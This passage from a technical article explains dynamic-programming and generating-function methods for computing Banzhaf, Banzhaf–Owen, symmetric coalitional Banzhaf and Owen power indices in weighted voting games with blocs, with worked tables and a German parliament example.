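| B1 (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
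| B2 (1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| C1 (3) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

The last row contains the coefficients of the full polynomial up to x^8. Staudacher, Kóczy and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Power Indices for Weighted Voting Games via Dynamic Programming*, define the table with one row per voter but note that in practice a program can keep a single row and overwrite it for each new voter.

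Overwriting works only if x runs from high to low, because the rule uses the old value of T(x − w), which a downward loop has not yet changed. Suppose the loop ran upwards while adding A1, the first voter, who has 3 votes. It would correctly set T(3) to 1, but at x = 6 it would add T(3) to T(6) and record a coalition of weight 6 that contains A1 twice. In terms of polynomials, the upward loop multiplies by 1 + x^3 + x^6 + ... instead of 1 + x^3, as if A1 could join a coalition any number of times.

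For the Shapley–Shubik index, the table has a second dimension for the size s. The rule becomes

new T(x, s) = old T(x, s) + old T(x − w, s − 1)

since the other members of a coalition that includes the new voter number one fewer. Here too, x has to run downwards if the program overwrites the table.

Voters with equal weights can also be added to the table together. The three voters of weight 3 contribute the factor (1 + x^3)^3 = 1 + 3x^3 + 3x^6 + x^9, whose binomial coefficients count the ways to choose none, one, two or all three of them. Matsui and Matsui use such coefficients in their version of the procedure, and they also start each pass at the highest weight reached so far to skip the empty part of the table.

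### Taking one voter out again

The finished table counts coalitions drawn from all the voters, but a voter's swings are coalitions of the other voters. It is quicker to build the complete table once and remove each voter from it separately than to build a new table without each voter, which would repeat nearly all the work.

Since adding a voter multiplies the polynomial by 1 + x^w, removing one divides it by the same factor. Let T' be the table without the voter. The complete table satisfies T(x) = T'(x) + T'(x − w), so

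T'(x) = T(x) − T'(x − w)

For x below w there is nothing to subtract, and T'(x) equals T(x). From there the program works upwards, because it needs the new value of the lower entry before it can calculate the higher one. The loop for removing a voter therefore runs in the opposite direction to the loop for adding one:

```
for each voter i, with weight w:
    for x = 0 up to q-1:
        T'(x) = T(x)
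        if x >= w:
            T'(x) = T'(x) - T'(x-w)
    swings(i) = T'(q-w) + ... + T'(q-1)
```

The program writes the result to a separate table because it uses T again for the next voter. In the example, voters of equal weight have equal numbers of swings, so three removals are enough. The entries to add up are in bold.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
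| All six voters | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 | |
| Without a voter of weight 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | **5** | **4** | **2** | 11 |
| Without the voter of weight 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | **6** | **3** | 9 |
| Without a voter of weight 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | **3** | 3 |

The row without a voter of weight 3 matches the row in the earlier table just before C1 joined, as it should.

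It is also possible to calculate a single entry of T' without the ones below it. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, write 1/(1 + x^w) as the infinite series 1 − x^w + x^(2w) − x^(3w) + ..., so that

T'(x) = T(x) − T(x − w) + T(x − 2w) − ...

until the weights become negative. For A1, T'(8) is T(8) − T(5) + T(2) = 6 − 6 + 2 = 2, in agreement with the table. The alternating signs have a simple meaning. Subtracting T(5) removes the coalitions of weight 8 that contain A1, but T(5) also includes coalitions that already contain A1 and cannot gain it a second time. Adding T(2) corrects for these.

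The version with sizes works in the same way:

T'(x, s) = T(x, s) − T'(x − w, s − 1)

The full committee has six coalitions of weight 6 with three members, each consisting of a voter of weight 3, A2 and a voter of weight 1. To find how many of them leave out A1, we subtract the number of two-member coalitions of weight 3 that do not contain A1. There are two of these, A2 with A3 and A2 with B2, so four remain. Kakimura and Terai's formula for the Shapley–Shubik index misprints the sum's starting weight as q − w − 1, although their derivation correctly starts at q − w. For A1, the wrong limit would include the four coalitions of weight 5, which still lose after A1 joins.

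Uno (2003), in *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games*, showed that computing the indices of all the voters need not take much longer than computing those of a few. For each voter i, his method combines a table for the voters listed before i with one for the voters listed after i. In the quotient game, A comes before B and C comes after it. B has a swing when the other members of its coalition have a total weight from 5 to 8. C alone cannot reach this range. If A joins with 6 votes, C has to stay out, so B has one swing. Uno uses running totals so that, for each weight in one table, the program can find the number of matching coalitions in the other in a single step.

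When Uno's program moves from one voter to the next, it saves memory by subtracting the most recently added voter from the first table instead of keeping a copy of every earlier stage. The finished table doesn't depend on the order in which voters were added, so we can treat any voter as the most recent one and remove it directly. Leech described this method a year before Uno's report. It is simpler to program and avoids a complication in the Shapley–Shubik case, where the two parts of a swing each have their own size and the factor depends on the sum of the sizes. Uno handles this complication by storing sums of factorials in the second table instead of plain counts.

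Another way to serve all the voters with one polynomial is to give each voter a variable of its own. Alonso Meijide and Casas Méndez (2009), in *Generating functions*, describe this method, which uses the factor 1 + x_j·z^(w_j) for voter j. The exponent of z is the weight, and the other variables show who is in the coalition. They combine it with a formula from Alan Taylor:

swings of i = 2 · (winning coalitions with i) − (all winning coalitions)

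The formula holds because adding i to a winning coalition without i gives another winning coalition, and the winning coalitions left after this pairing are the ones that need i to win. It also works with counts from a table. In the example committee, 17 coalitions win and 14 of them contain A1, so A1 has 2 × 14 − 17 = 11 swings. The polynomial with separate variables loses the main advantage of generating functions, because each coalition has its own term and no terms merge. Expanding it for six voters therefore means listing all 64 coalitions.

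### Counting down from the full weight

When the quota is high, most of the table concerns losing coalitions far below it. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, therefore also counts in the other direction. His procedure starts with the coalition of all voters, which has weight W, and lets voters leave. It keeps only the entries for winning coalitions, from q to W:

```
T(W) = 1
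T(q), ..., T(W-1) = 0
for each voter, with weight w:
    for x = q+w up to W:
        T(x-w) = T(x-w) + T(x)
```

Here x must increase, because the program adds the entry at x to the entry at x − w and must read each entry before changing it. Otherwise the same voter could leave twice.

The table has W − q + 1 entries. For the quotient game [9; 6, 4, 3], these are the five entries from 9 to 13, instead of the nine from 0 to 8. We begin with one coalition at 13. The inner loop does not run for bloc A, which has 6 votes, because q + w = 15 exceeds W = 13. A has a veto, so no coalition wins without it. When B leaves the full coalition, 9 votes remain, which adds a coalition at 9. When C leaves it, 10 remain, which adds one at 10. If C also left the coalition at 9, only 6 votes would remain, which is below the table's lowest entry. The finished table has one coalition each at 13, 10 and 9, and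 zeros at 12 and 11.

To find a voter's swings, we now count the winning coalitions that contain the voter. Let U(x) be the number of these with weight x. A coalition of weight x without the voter becomes one of weight x + w when the voter joins, so

U(x) = T(x) − U(x + w)

where U is zero above W. The program calculates U from W down to q. A winning coalition needs the voter exactly when its weight is from q to q + w − 1, so the swings are the sum of U over this range. The entries in bold are the ones within the range that are not zero.

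| | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions, T | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| With A (6) | **1** | **1** | 0 | 0 | **1** | 3 |
| With B (4) | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With C (3) | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The entry at 13 counts for A but not for B or C, because the full coalition still wins if either of them leaves.

Counting from above mirrors counting from below, because the voters left out of a coalition of weight x weigh W − x, so T(x) = T(W − x). The coefficients of the example committee's polynomial therefore read the same in both directions. A program that can only count from below can use W − q + 1 as its quota and leave the weights unchanged. The example committee then becomes [5; 3, 2, 1, 3, 1, 3]. Without A1, the table for weights 0 to 4 is 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. The swings are the coalitions of weight 2 to 4, and there are again 2 + 4 + 5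 = 11. The Shapley–Shubik indices also stay the same, because a swing with s members corresponds to one with n − s − 1 members, and the factor s!(n−s−1)!/n! is equal for both.

Either half of the table is also enough to find the number of winning coalitions. In the example committee, the entries for weights 0 to 8 add up to 47 losing coalitions, so 64 − 47 = 17 coalitions win.

The shorter table has Δ = min(q, W − q + 1) entries. With a simple majority, the two tables are almost the same length because each covers about half of W. With the IMF's 85% majority, the table counted from above covers only the top 15% of the range of coalition weights, so it is less than a fifth as long as the table counted from below.

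Kurz also reduces unnecessarily large weights beforehand. A voter with more than q votes wins alone, so one can lower its weight to q. For a voter with a veto, one can lower the weight to W − q + 1 and subtract the same number of votes from the quota. Applied to bloc A, this turns [9; 6, 4, 3] into [8; 5, 4, 3], in which A still wins with either partner and B and C together still lose. This change is safe only for the quotient game on its own, because calculating the power of A's members as well requires the bloc's weight to remain the sum of theirs.

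### Storing every weight or only those that occur

Kurz argues that generating functions and dynamic programming, which many papers treat as two different methods, differ only in how they store the coalition counts. A dynamic programming table has an entry for every weight up to its limit, including weights that no coalition has, while computer algebra systems store a polynomial as a list of its non-zero terms.

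To add a voter of weight w to a list, a program merges the list with a copy in which every weight is w higher, adding the counts of any weight that appears in both. For the quotient game, the weights in the list start as {0} and become {0, 6}, then {0, 4, 6, 10}, and then {0, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 13}. This does not require a computer algebra system. Uno suggests a linked list of the non-zero entries for his tables.

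The length of the list depends on how often coalitions have equal weights. Alonso-Meijide, Casas-Méndez and Fiestras-Janeiro give bounds for a more general case in *Computing Banzhaf-Coleman and Shapley-Shubik power indices with incompatible players*. For an ordinary weighted vote with n voters of positive weight, these bounds imply at least n + 1 different weights and at most the smaller of 2^n and W + 1. The minimum occurs when all voters have the same weight, because a coalition's weight then depends only on its size.

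In the example committee, all 14 weights from 0 to 13 occur, so a list would take more space than a full table, because each entry has to store its weight as well as its count. In a full table, an entry's position gives its weight, so the program can look up T(x − w) directly, without searching or merging. This makes the full table the better choice for many voters with small weights, and Staudacher and colleagues use it for their algorithms with blocs.

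Most entries in the table can be in use even when only a few weights matter for a particular voter. Alonso Meijide and Casas Méndez work through the game [30; 28, 16, 5, 4, 3, 3]. The voter with 16 votes is decisive when it joins a coalition weighing from 14 to 29, and the other voters can form coalitions of only two weights in this range, 15 and 28. But in the table for all six voters, 23 of the 30 weights below the quota occur.

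The list is much better than a full table when there are a few voters with large weights. Leech's data for the IMF have a total of 2,118,076 votes. If the members formed ten blocs, the quotient game would have at most 1,024 coalitions, so at most about one entry in 2,000 in a full table of weights could be non-zero. This advantage can disappear quickly as the number of blocs grows, because each additional bloc can double the length of the list. With 21 blocs there are 2,097,152 coalitions, almost as many as there are votes.

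In a committee with blocs, the best choice can therefore differ between the two levels. A list is better for ten blocs with hundreds of thousands of votes each. Inside a bloc of 60 members with at most 5 votes each, a full table is shorter and simpler, because the around 10^18 coalitions have at most 301 possible weights.

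## Computing the Banzhaf–Owen and symmetric coalitional Banzhaf indices

With blocs, the polynomial for a voter has one factor for each other bloc and one for each fellow member. Bowles and Alonso-Meijide (2005), in *Generating Functions for Coalitional Power Indices*, worked out such polynomials for voting with blocs. For a voter i in bloc k, we multiply

- (1 + x^(W_l)) for every other bloc l, where W_l is the bloc's total weight, and
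- (1 + x^(w_j)) for every fellow member j of voter i.

Voter i and bloc k as a whole have no factor of their own. For A1 in the example committee, the other blocs are B with 4 votes and C with 3, and the fellow members are A2 with 2 votes and A3 with 1:

(1 + x^4)(1 + x^3)(1 + x^2)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x^2 + 2x^3 + 2x^4 + 2x^5 + 2x^6 + 2x^7 + x^8 + x^9 + x^10

### Why the other blocs stay whole

If B1 and B2 could join separately, they would contribute the factors (1 + x^3)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x^3 + x^4. The term x stands for B2 alone and x^3 for B1 alone. The bloc's factor 1 + x^4 keeps only the term 1, where both members stay out, and x^4, where both join, so multiplying out the factors never produces a coalition that splits B.

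It also produces every permitted coalition exactly once, because choosing one term from each bracket means choosing a set R of other blocs and a set T of fellow members. *Implementing generating functions to obtain power indices with coalition configuration* (Rodríguez-Veiga, Novoa-Flores and Casas-Méndez, 2015) proves this for a more general model in which blocs can overlap. Its formula has an extra variable for each voter to correct for voters who enter a coalition twice. When blocs do not overlap, no voter can enter twice, so the extra variables drop out.

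The swings are again the coefficients from x^(q−w_i) to x^(q−1). For the members of A, this gives the following.

| Voter | Factors for B and C | Factors for fellow members | Coefficients to add | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (3) | (1 + x^4)(1 + x^3) | (1 + x^2)(1 + x) | 2, 2, 1 at x^6, x^7, x^8 | 5 |
| A2 (2) | (1 + x^4)(1 + x^3) | (1 + x^3)(1 + x) | 3, 2 at x^7, x^8 | 5 |
| A3 (1) | (1 + x^4)(1 + x^3) | (1 + x^3)(1 + x^2) | 1 at x^8 | 1 |

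The coefficients of each polynomial add up to 2^(m−1) · 2^(p_k−1) = 16, the number of cases. The Banzhaf–Owen indices are therefore 5/16, 5/16 and 1/16.

The polynomials save time only if the program merges terms of equal weight. The R program that Rodríguez-Veiga and colleagues provide instead lists every combination of fellow members and other blocs and then picks out those with the right weight, so each additional bloc or member doubles its work.

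### Marking the fellow members

The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index also needs t, the number of fellow members in each swing. We add the variable y to the factors of the fellow members but not to those of the other blocs, because the outer weight is 1/2^(m−1) however many blocs have joined. For A1, the product is

(1 + x^4)(1 + x^3)(1 + y·x^2)(1 + y·x)

and the part with weights 6 to 8 is

(y + y^2)x^6 + (1 + y^2)x^7 + y·x^8

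The three brackets sum to 1 + 2y + 2y^2, so A1 has one swing without fellow members, two with one fellow member and two with both. The inner weights t!(p_k−t−1)!/p_k! are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 for t = 0, 1 and 2, and the outer weight is 1/4, so A1's index is again 1/3.

*Generating Functions of Weighted Voting Games, MacMahon’s Partition Analysis, and Clifford Algebras* gives a single generating function that includes those for the Banzhaf–Owen, symmetric coalitional Banzhaf and Owen indices as special cases.

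### From the vote between blocs to the vote inside one

Multiplying out a separate polynomial for every voter repeats much of the work, since the members of a bloc all face the same other blocs. The earlier table method in Molinero and Blasco's *Coalitional Power Indices Applied to Voting Systems* (2020) has the same drawback. It treats voter i's fellow members and the other blocs as the m + p_k − 2 players of one game and counts that game's coalitions separately for each voter. The paper's printed formula for the Banzhaf–Owen index also wrongly starts with coalitions of one player instead of the empty coalition, so it gives too low an index to a voter who can win alone. In the game [4; 4, 2, 1] without partnerships, for example, the first voter would get 3/4 instead of 1.

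Staudacher and colleagues build one table for the vote between blocs and then one for each bloc, shared by all its members. They count down from the full weight W, so the tables run from q to W. Both levels use the same routine to enter voters into a table, and only the starting table differs. For the vote between blocs, it contains only the coalition of all voters. For the vote inside bloc k, it contains the winning coalitions of whole blocs that include bloc k.

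The procedure for the Banzhaf–Owen index has four steps:

1. Build the table T of the quotient game.
2. For bloc k, use the removal rule to keep only the coalitions that contain the bloc. Call this table K.
3. Enter the members of bloc k into K one by one. Every coalition in K starts with all the members, and each step adds the coalitions that the member in question has left.
4. For each member i, extract the coalitions that contain i into a table U, and add up its entries from q to q + w_i − 1.

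In code, with the coalitions of weight above W counted as zero:

```
T = table of the quotient game, from q to W
for each bloc k:
    for x = W down to q:
        K(x) = T(x) - K(x+W_k)
    for each member j of bloc k:
        for x = q+w_j up to W:
            K(x-w_j) = K(x-w_j) + K(x)
    for each member i of bloc k:
        for x = W down to q:
            U(x) = K(x) - U(x+w_i)
        swings(i) = U(q) + ... + U(q+w_i-1)
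        index(i) = swings(i) / 2^(m+p_k-2)
```

The program must keep T unchanged because it uses T again for the next bloc. The tables for bloc A are below, with the entries to add up in bold.

| | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient game, T | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Coalitions with bloc A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| After entering A1 (3) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
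| After entering A2 (2) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| After entering A3 (1) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| With A1 | **2** | **2** | **1** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| With A2 | **3** | **2** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| With A3 | **1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three coalitions of weight 9 after step 3 are C with all of A, B with A1 and A2, and B and C with A2 alone. A1 belongs to the first two, and both would lose without it.

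The bold entries in the rows for A1 and A2 are the coefficients from the polynomials, shifted by the voter's own weight. A1's 2, 2 and 1 stood at weights 6, 7 and 8 before A1 joined, and now stand at 9, 10 and 11. The two methods agree because letting members leave a full bloc is the same as letting them join an empty one:

x^6 (1 + x^−3)(1 + x^−2)(1 + x^−1) = (1 + x^3)(1 + x^2)(1 + x)

A program that counts from below instead starts the inner stage with the coalitions that leave out bloc k, and lets its members join.

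The procedure handles all the votes inside bloc k together, although there can be as many as 2^(m−1) of them, one for each set R of other blocs. It combines all sets R with the same weight into one entry of the starting table, then enters the members' weights into the table only once for all sets R.

### Leaving out coalitions without the bloc

For bloc A, the second step changes nothing, because A has a veto and so belongs to every winning coalition. A program that skipped this step would therefore give the right results for A but wrong ones for bloc B.

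In the quotient game, A and C form a winning coalition of weight 9 without B. Keeping only the coalitions with B changes the table from 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Entering B1 and B2 gives 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, so B1 has two swings and B2 has none. With m = 3 and p_k = 2 there are 8 cases, so the indices are 1/4 and 0.

If we start from the full quotient table, the program treats the coalition of A and C as if it contained B and lets B's members leave it. The final table is then 3, 2, 0, 1, 1, in which B1 appears to have three swings and B2 one. This would give B2 an index of 1/8, although B2 cannot change any outcome.

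A and C together win without B's votes, and the correct table for B includes this coalition as one of the two with weight 9. It would appear once too often in the full starting table. In the correct table, it arises when both B1 and B2 leave the coalition of all voters. Step 4 removes it from their counts because it contains neither of them.

A bloc with one member does not need an inner stage. Entering C1 into the table for bloc C and then extracting the coalitions with C1 returns the starting table, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. C1's swings are the entries from 9 to 11, which contain one of the four cases, so the index is 1/4.

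Staudacher and colleagues have added the procedure to their free program EPIC. Its input file lists each bloc's weights on its own line, separated by commas. The example committee is entered as 3,2,1 on the first line, 3,1 on the second and 3 on the third.

### Adding sizes to the inner table

For the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index, the first two steps stay the same. The inner table then gets a second dimension, s, the number of members of bloc k in the coalition. At the start, every coalition contains the whole bloc, so the counts from K go into the row s = p_k and all other rows are zero. Whenever a member leaves, the coalition moves down one row:

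```
C(x, p_k) = K(x) for x = q, ..., W, where K is the table from step 2
all other C(x, s) = 0
for each member j of bloc k:
    for x = q+w_j up to W:
        for s = 2 up to p_k:
            C(x-w_j, s-1) = C(x-w_j, s-1) + C(x, s)
```

For bloc A, this splits the finished row 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 by the number of A's members.

| Members of A in the coalition | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
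| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To extract the coalitions that contain voter i, the program has to match the sizes as well as the weights:

U(x, s) = C(x, s) − U(x + w_i, s + 1)

Each coalition with s members that excludes i corresponds to one with s + 1 members that includes i. For example, the only coalition of weight 10 with two members of A consists of B, C, A2 and A3. Adding A1 gives the coalition of all voters, with weight 13 and three members of A. U(10, 2) for A1 is therefore 1 − 1 = 0.

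The loop over s starts at 2, so the table has no row for coalitions without members of the bloc. No such row is needed, because U counts only coalitions that contain voter i. The rows therefore do not always add up to the table without sizes. They do for A, which has a veto. For B, they correctly add up to 1, 2, 0, 1, 1 instead of 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, because the coalition of A and C contains no member of B.

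Since s includes voter i, the number of fellow members is t = s − 1. For each t, we sum U(x, t + 1) over weights x from q to q + w_i − 1 and apply the inner weight.

| Voter | Swings with t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | Weighted sum | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| A2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Inner weight | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | | |

The last column is the weighted sum times the outer weight of 1/4. A program that used s in place of t would weight the swings incorrectly, and for s = 3 it would have to compute the factorial of −1.

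### Why one set of indices adds up to 3/4 and the other to 11/16

The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf indices of A's members add up to 3/4, which is A's Banzhaf index in the quotient game. Their Banzhaf–Owen indices add up to only 11/16.

We can trace the difference to a single case by looking at the votes inside A separately.

| Other blocs that have joined | Vote inside A | Banzhaf indices of A1, A2, A3 | Sum | Shapley–Shubik indices of A1, A2, A3 | Sum |
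|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A cannot win | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| C | [6; 3, 2, 1] | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| B | [5; 3, 2, 1] | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 |
| B and C | [2; 3, 2, 1] | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 |

Averaging each voter's values over the four rows gives the Banzhaf–Owen index on the left and the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index on the right. The sums differ only in the row where C has joined and B has not. A then needs all six of its votes, so each member is decisive only if both of the others vote yes, which happens in one of four cases. The members' Banzhaf indices therefore add up to 3/4 instead of 1. This row has a weight of 1/4, so the Banzhaf–Owen total is 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16 lower than the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf total.

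The Banzhaf sum can also be too large, as in the game [5; 3, 1, 1, 1, 3] where the three single-vote members form a bloc. The bloc can change the outcome only when exactly one of the other two voters has joined, which happens in half of the cases. It must then supply two of its three votes, so each member is decisive in two of four cases and the three inner indices add up to 3/2. The Banzhaf–Owen total is therefore 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4.

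The three blocs are interchangeable in this game's quotient game, [5; 3, 3, 3]. The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index gives each of the middle bloc's three members 1/6, so that bloc's total is 1/2, the same as each of the others. *Modification of the Banzhaf value for games with a coalition structure* (2002), which introduced this index, calls this equal treatment of interchangeable blocs symmetry in the quotient game. The Banzhaf–Owen index lacks this property, since it gives the middle bloc a total of 3/4 and each of the others 1/2.

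### A governing coalition

Molinero and Blasco apply the Banzhaf–Owen index to the German parliament of 2019. The governing parties, CDU, SPD and CSU, had 200, 153 and 46 of the 709 seats and count as one bloc. The other four parties had 94, 80, 69 and 67 seats, and each counts as its own bloc. The quota is 355, so the governing bloc can win alone with its 399 seats.

With m = 5 blocs and 3 members in the government bloc, each governing party has 2^4 · 2^2 = 64 cases. Both procedures give exact results.

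| Party | Swings with t = 0, 1, 2 | All swings | Banzhaf–Owen | Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 8, 20, 8 | 36 | 9/16 | 13/24 |
| SPD | 5, 14, 5 | 24 | 3/8 | 17/48 |
| CSU | 1, 6, 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 5/48 |
| Sum | | 68 | 17/16 | 1 |

Molinero and Blasco instead report each party's percentage of the total swings. By this measure, the CDU's power rises from 29.0% without blocs to 52.9% with the governing bloc, and they conclude that each party's power changes a lot. But the CDU has 36 swings in 64 cases either way, because the other four parties vote alone whether or not the government forms a bloc. The SPD's and CSU's swing counts don't change either. Only the opposition's power changes, falling to zero. This reduces the total from 124 swings to 68, which raises the governing parties' percentages.

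Swing counts are therefore worth keeping alongside any percentages. The R package that Armijos-Toro, Alonso-Meijide and colleagues describe in *Package 'powerindexR'* has an option for each. It computes the Banzhaf–Owen index when the user supplies a list of each voter's bloc.

The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index does change for the governing parties. Without blocs, it equals the Banzhaf index, which is 9/16, 3/8 and 1/8 for the three parties. Forming the bloc lowers each value by 1/48. The bloc decides every vote, so its index in the quotient game is 1, and the members' indices, which previously added up to 17/16, must now add up to 1.

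## Computing the Owen index

The Owen index has the same inner weights as the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index, but its outer weight, r!(m−r−1)!/m!, depends on r, the number of other blocs that have joined the coalition. With three blocs, the outer weight is 1/3 when r is 0 or 2 and 1/6 when r is 1. The ratio between the largest and smallest outer weights grows quickly with the number of blocs. With 20 blocs, the outer weight is 1/20 when r is 0 or 19 and 1/1,847,560 when r is 9 or 10.

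Two swings of equal weight can therefore count differently. Blocs B and C together have 7 votes, as do bloc B, A2 and A3. Both coalitions are swings for A1 with an inner weight of 1/3, because the first contains neither of A1's fellow members and the second contains both. But the first counts for 1/9 and the second for only 1/18, because the first contains two other blocs and the second contains one. A table that merges all coalitions of weight 7 can't distinguish them, so the count has to record r, the number of other blocs, as well as the weight and t, the number of fellow members.

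### A third variable

In the polynomial for the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index, the variable y marks the fellow members. We now add a variable z to mark the other blocs. For a voter i in bloc k, we multiply

- (1 + z·x^(W_l)) for every other bloc l, and
- (1 + y·x^(w_j)) for every fellow member j of voter i.

In each term of the product, the exponent of x is the coalition's weight, the exponent of y is t and the exponent of z is r. Rodríguez-Veiga and colleagues prove this formula, again for the more general model in which blocs can overlap. For A1, the product is

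(1 + z·x^4)(1 + z·x^3)(1 + y·x^2)(1 + y·x)

and the part with weights 6 to 8 is

(yz + y^2·z)x^6 + (y^2·z + z^2)x^7 + yz^2·x^8

The two terms in x^7 represent the two coalitions with 7 votes, which the extra variable now distinguishes. Sorting the five swings by r and t gives the following.

| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | Outer weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| r = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/6 |
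| r = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Inner weight | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | |

A1's Owen index is the sum of the entries after each is multiplied by its two weights: 1/6 · (1/6 + 2/3) + 1/3 · (1/3 + 1/6) = 11/36.

The older table method of Molinero and Blasco also records three numbers for each coalition: its weight, its number of fellow members and its total number of players, counting every other bloc as one player. Subtracting the second number from the third gives r. The printed formula for the Owen index has two mistakes. It lacks a factorial sign, and it starts the number of fellow members at 1, which leaves out every swing with t = 0. Even with the factorial restored, A1 would get 7/36 instead of 11/36, and C1, who has no fellow members, would get 0. The paper's program presumably does not follow the printed formula, since the published results give power to parties that form a bloc of one.

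### Why one vote inside the bloc is not enough

A separate polynomial for each voter again repeats work that the members of a bloc could share. In Owen's original construction, they do share a single game inside the bloc. It assigns a worth to every set of members, namely the Shapley–Shubik index that the bloc would have in the quotient game if it had only those members' votes. For bloc A, the worths are:

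| Members of A | Vote between the blocs | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | [9; 1, 4, 3] | 0 |
| A2 | [9; 2, 4, 3] | 1/3 |
| A1 | [9; 3, 4, 3] | 1/3 |
| A2 and A3 | [9; 3, 4, 3] | 1/3 |
| A1 and A3 | [9; 4, 4, 3] | 1/3 |
| A1 and A2 | [9; 5, 4, 3] | 1/2 |
| All three | [9; 6, 4, 3] | 2/3 |

A member's Owen index is its Shapley value in this game, which is the average amount it adds to the worth when the members join in random order. A3 adds to the worth only when it joins last, raising it from 1/2 to 2/3. It joins last in a third of the orders, so its index is 1/3 · 1/6 = 1/18.

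In this game, a set of members can be worth 1/3 or 1/2 as well as 0 or 1, so the game is not a vote. It has no swings, and the tables that count swings do not apply. Staudacher and colleagues solve this problem with an approach from Malawski (2004), *‘‘Counting’’ power indices for games with a priori unions*, which proposes a method for extending every index based on counting swings to committees with blocs. Malawski observed that several ordinary votes inside the bloc can replace the single game.

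For bloc A, these votes are [5; 3, 2, 1] if only B has joined, [6; 3, 2, 1] if only C has, and [2; 3, 2, 1] if both have, as in the earlier examples. Each is weighted by the outer weight of the blocs that have joined, which is 1/6 for the first two and 1/3 for the third. A1 and A2 together have 5 votes, so they meet the quota in the first and third cases but not in the second. Their worth is therefore 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, as in the table.

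The outer weight depends only on r, the number of other blocs that have joined, so all the votes with the same r can share a table. Each bloc therefore needs at most m tables.

### The published procedure

Staudacher and colleagues build their procedure for the Owen index on these m tables. The quotient table T now has a second dimension, s, for the number of blocs in the coalition. The program extracts the coalitions that contain bloc k, as before, and then runs the inner stage separately for every r:

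```
T(x, s) = table of the quotient game by weight and number of blocs
for each bloc k:
    for x = W down to q:
        for s = 1 up to m:
            K(x, s) = T(x, s) - K(x+W_k, s+1)
    for r = 0 up to m-1:
        C(x, p_k) = K(x, r+1) for x = q, ..., W
        all other C(x, s) = 0
        enter the members of bloc k into C
        for each member i of bloc k:
            extract the coalitions with i from C
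            count the swings of i for each t
            add them to index(i), times the outer and inner weights
```

Entries outside a table count as zero. The inner table C records the number of members of bloc k. Entering and extracting members works as it does for the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index. The starting values come from K(x, r+1) because s includes bloc k itself.

Bloc A starts with these three layers:

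| | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The layer for r = 0 is empty because A has only 6 votes of its own. In the layer for r = 1, A has joined with C (9 votes) or with B (10 votes). After the inner stage, the layers give the following numbers of swings for t = 0, 1 and 2.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
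|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| r = 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A1's numbers match those from the polynomial. A2 has the same numbers and therefore the same index. A3's single swing has weight 1/6 · 1/3 = 1/18.

### Adding the layers first

The procedure runs the inner stage m times for each bloc, so a committee with 20 blocs needs up to 400 runs, but one run per bloc is enough. Staudacher and colleagues do not include this shortcut, but we can derive it from their formula.

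The polynomial shows why it works. For the members of A, the factors of the other blocs multiply out to

(1 + z·x^4)(1 + z·x^3) = 1 + z(x^3 + x^4) + z^2·x^7

The factors of A's own members contain no z. It therefore makes no difference whether we multiply by them first and then replace each z^r by its outer weight, or the other way round. If we replace z^r first, z disappears before the inner stage begins. To keep whole numbers, we use r!(m−r−1)! and leave the division by m! until the end. With three blocs, this means replacing 1 by 2, z by 1 and z^2 by 2:

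2 + x^3 + x^4 + 2x^7

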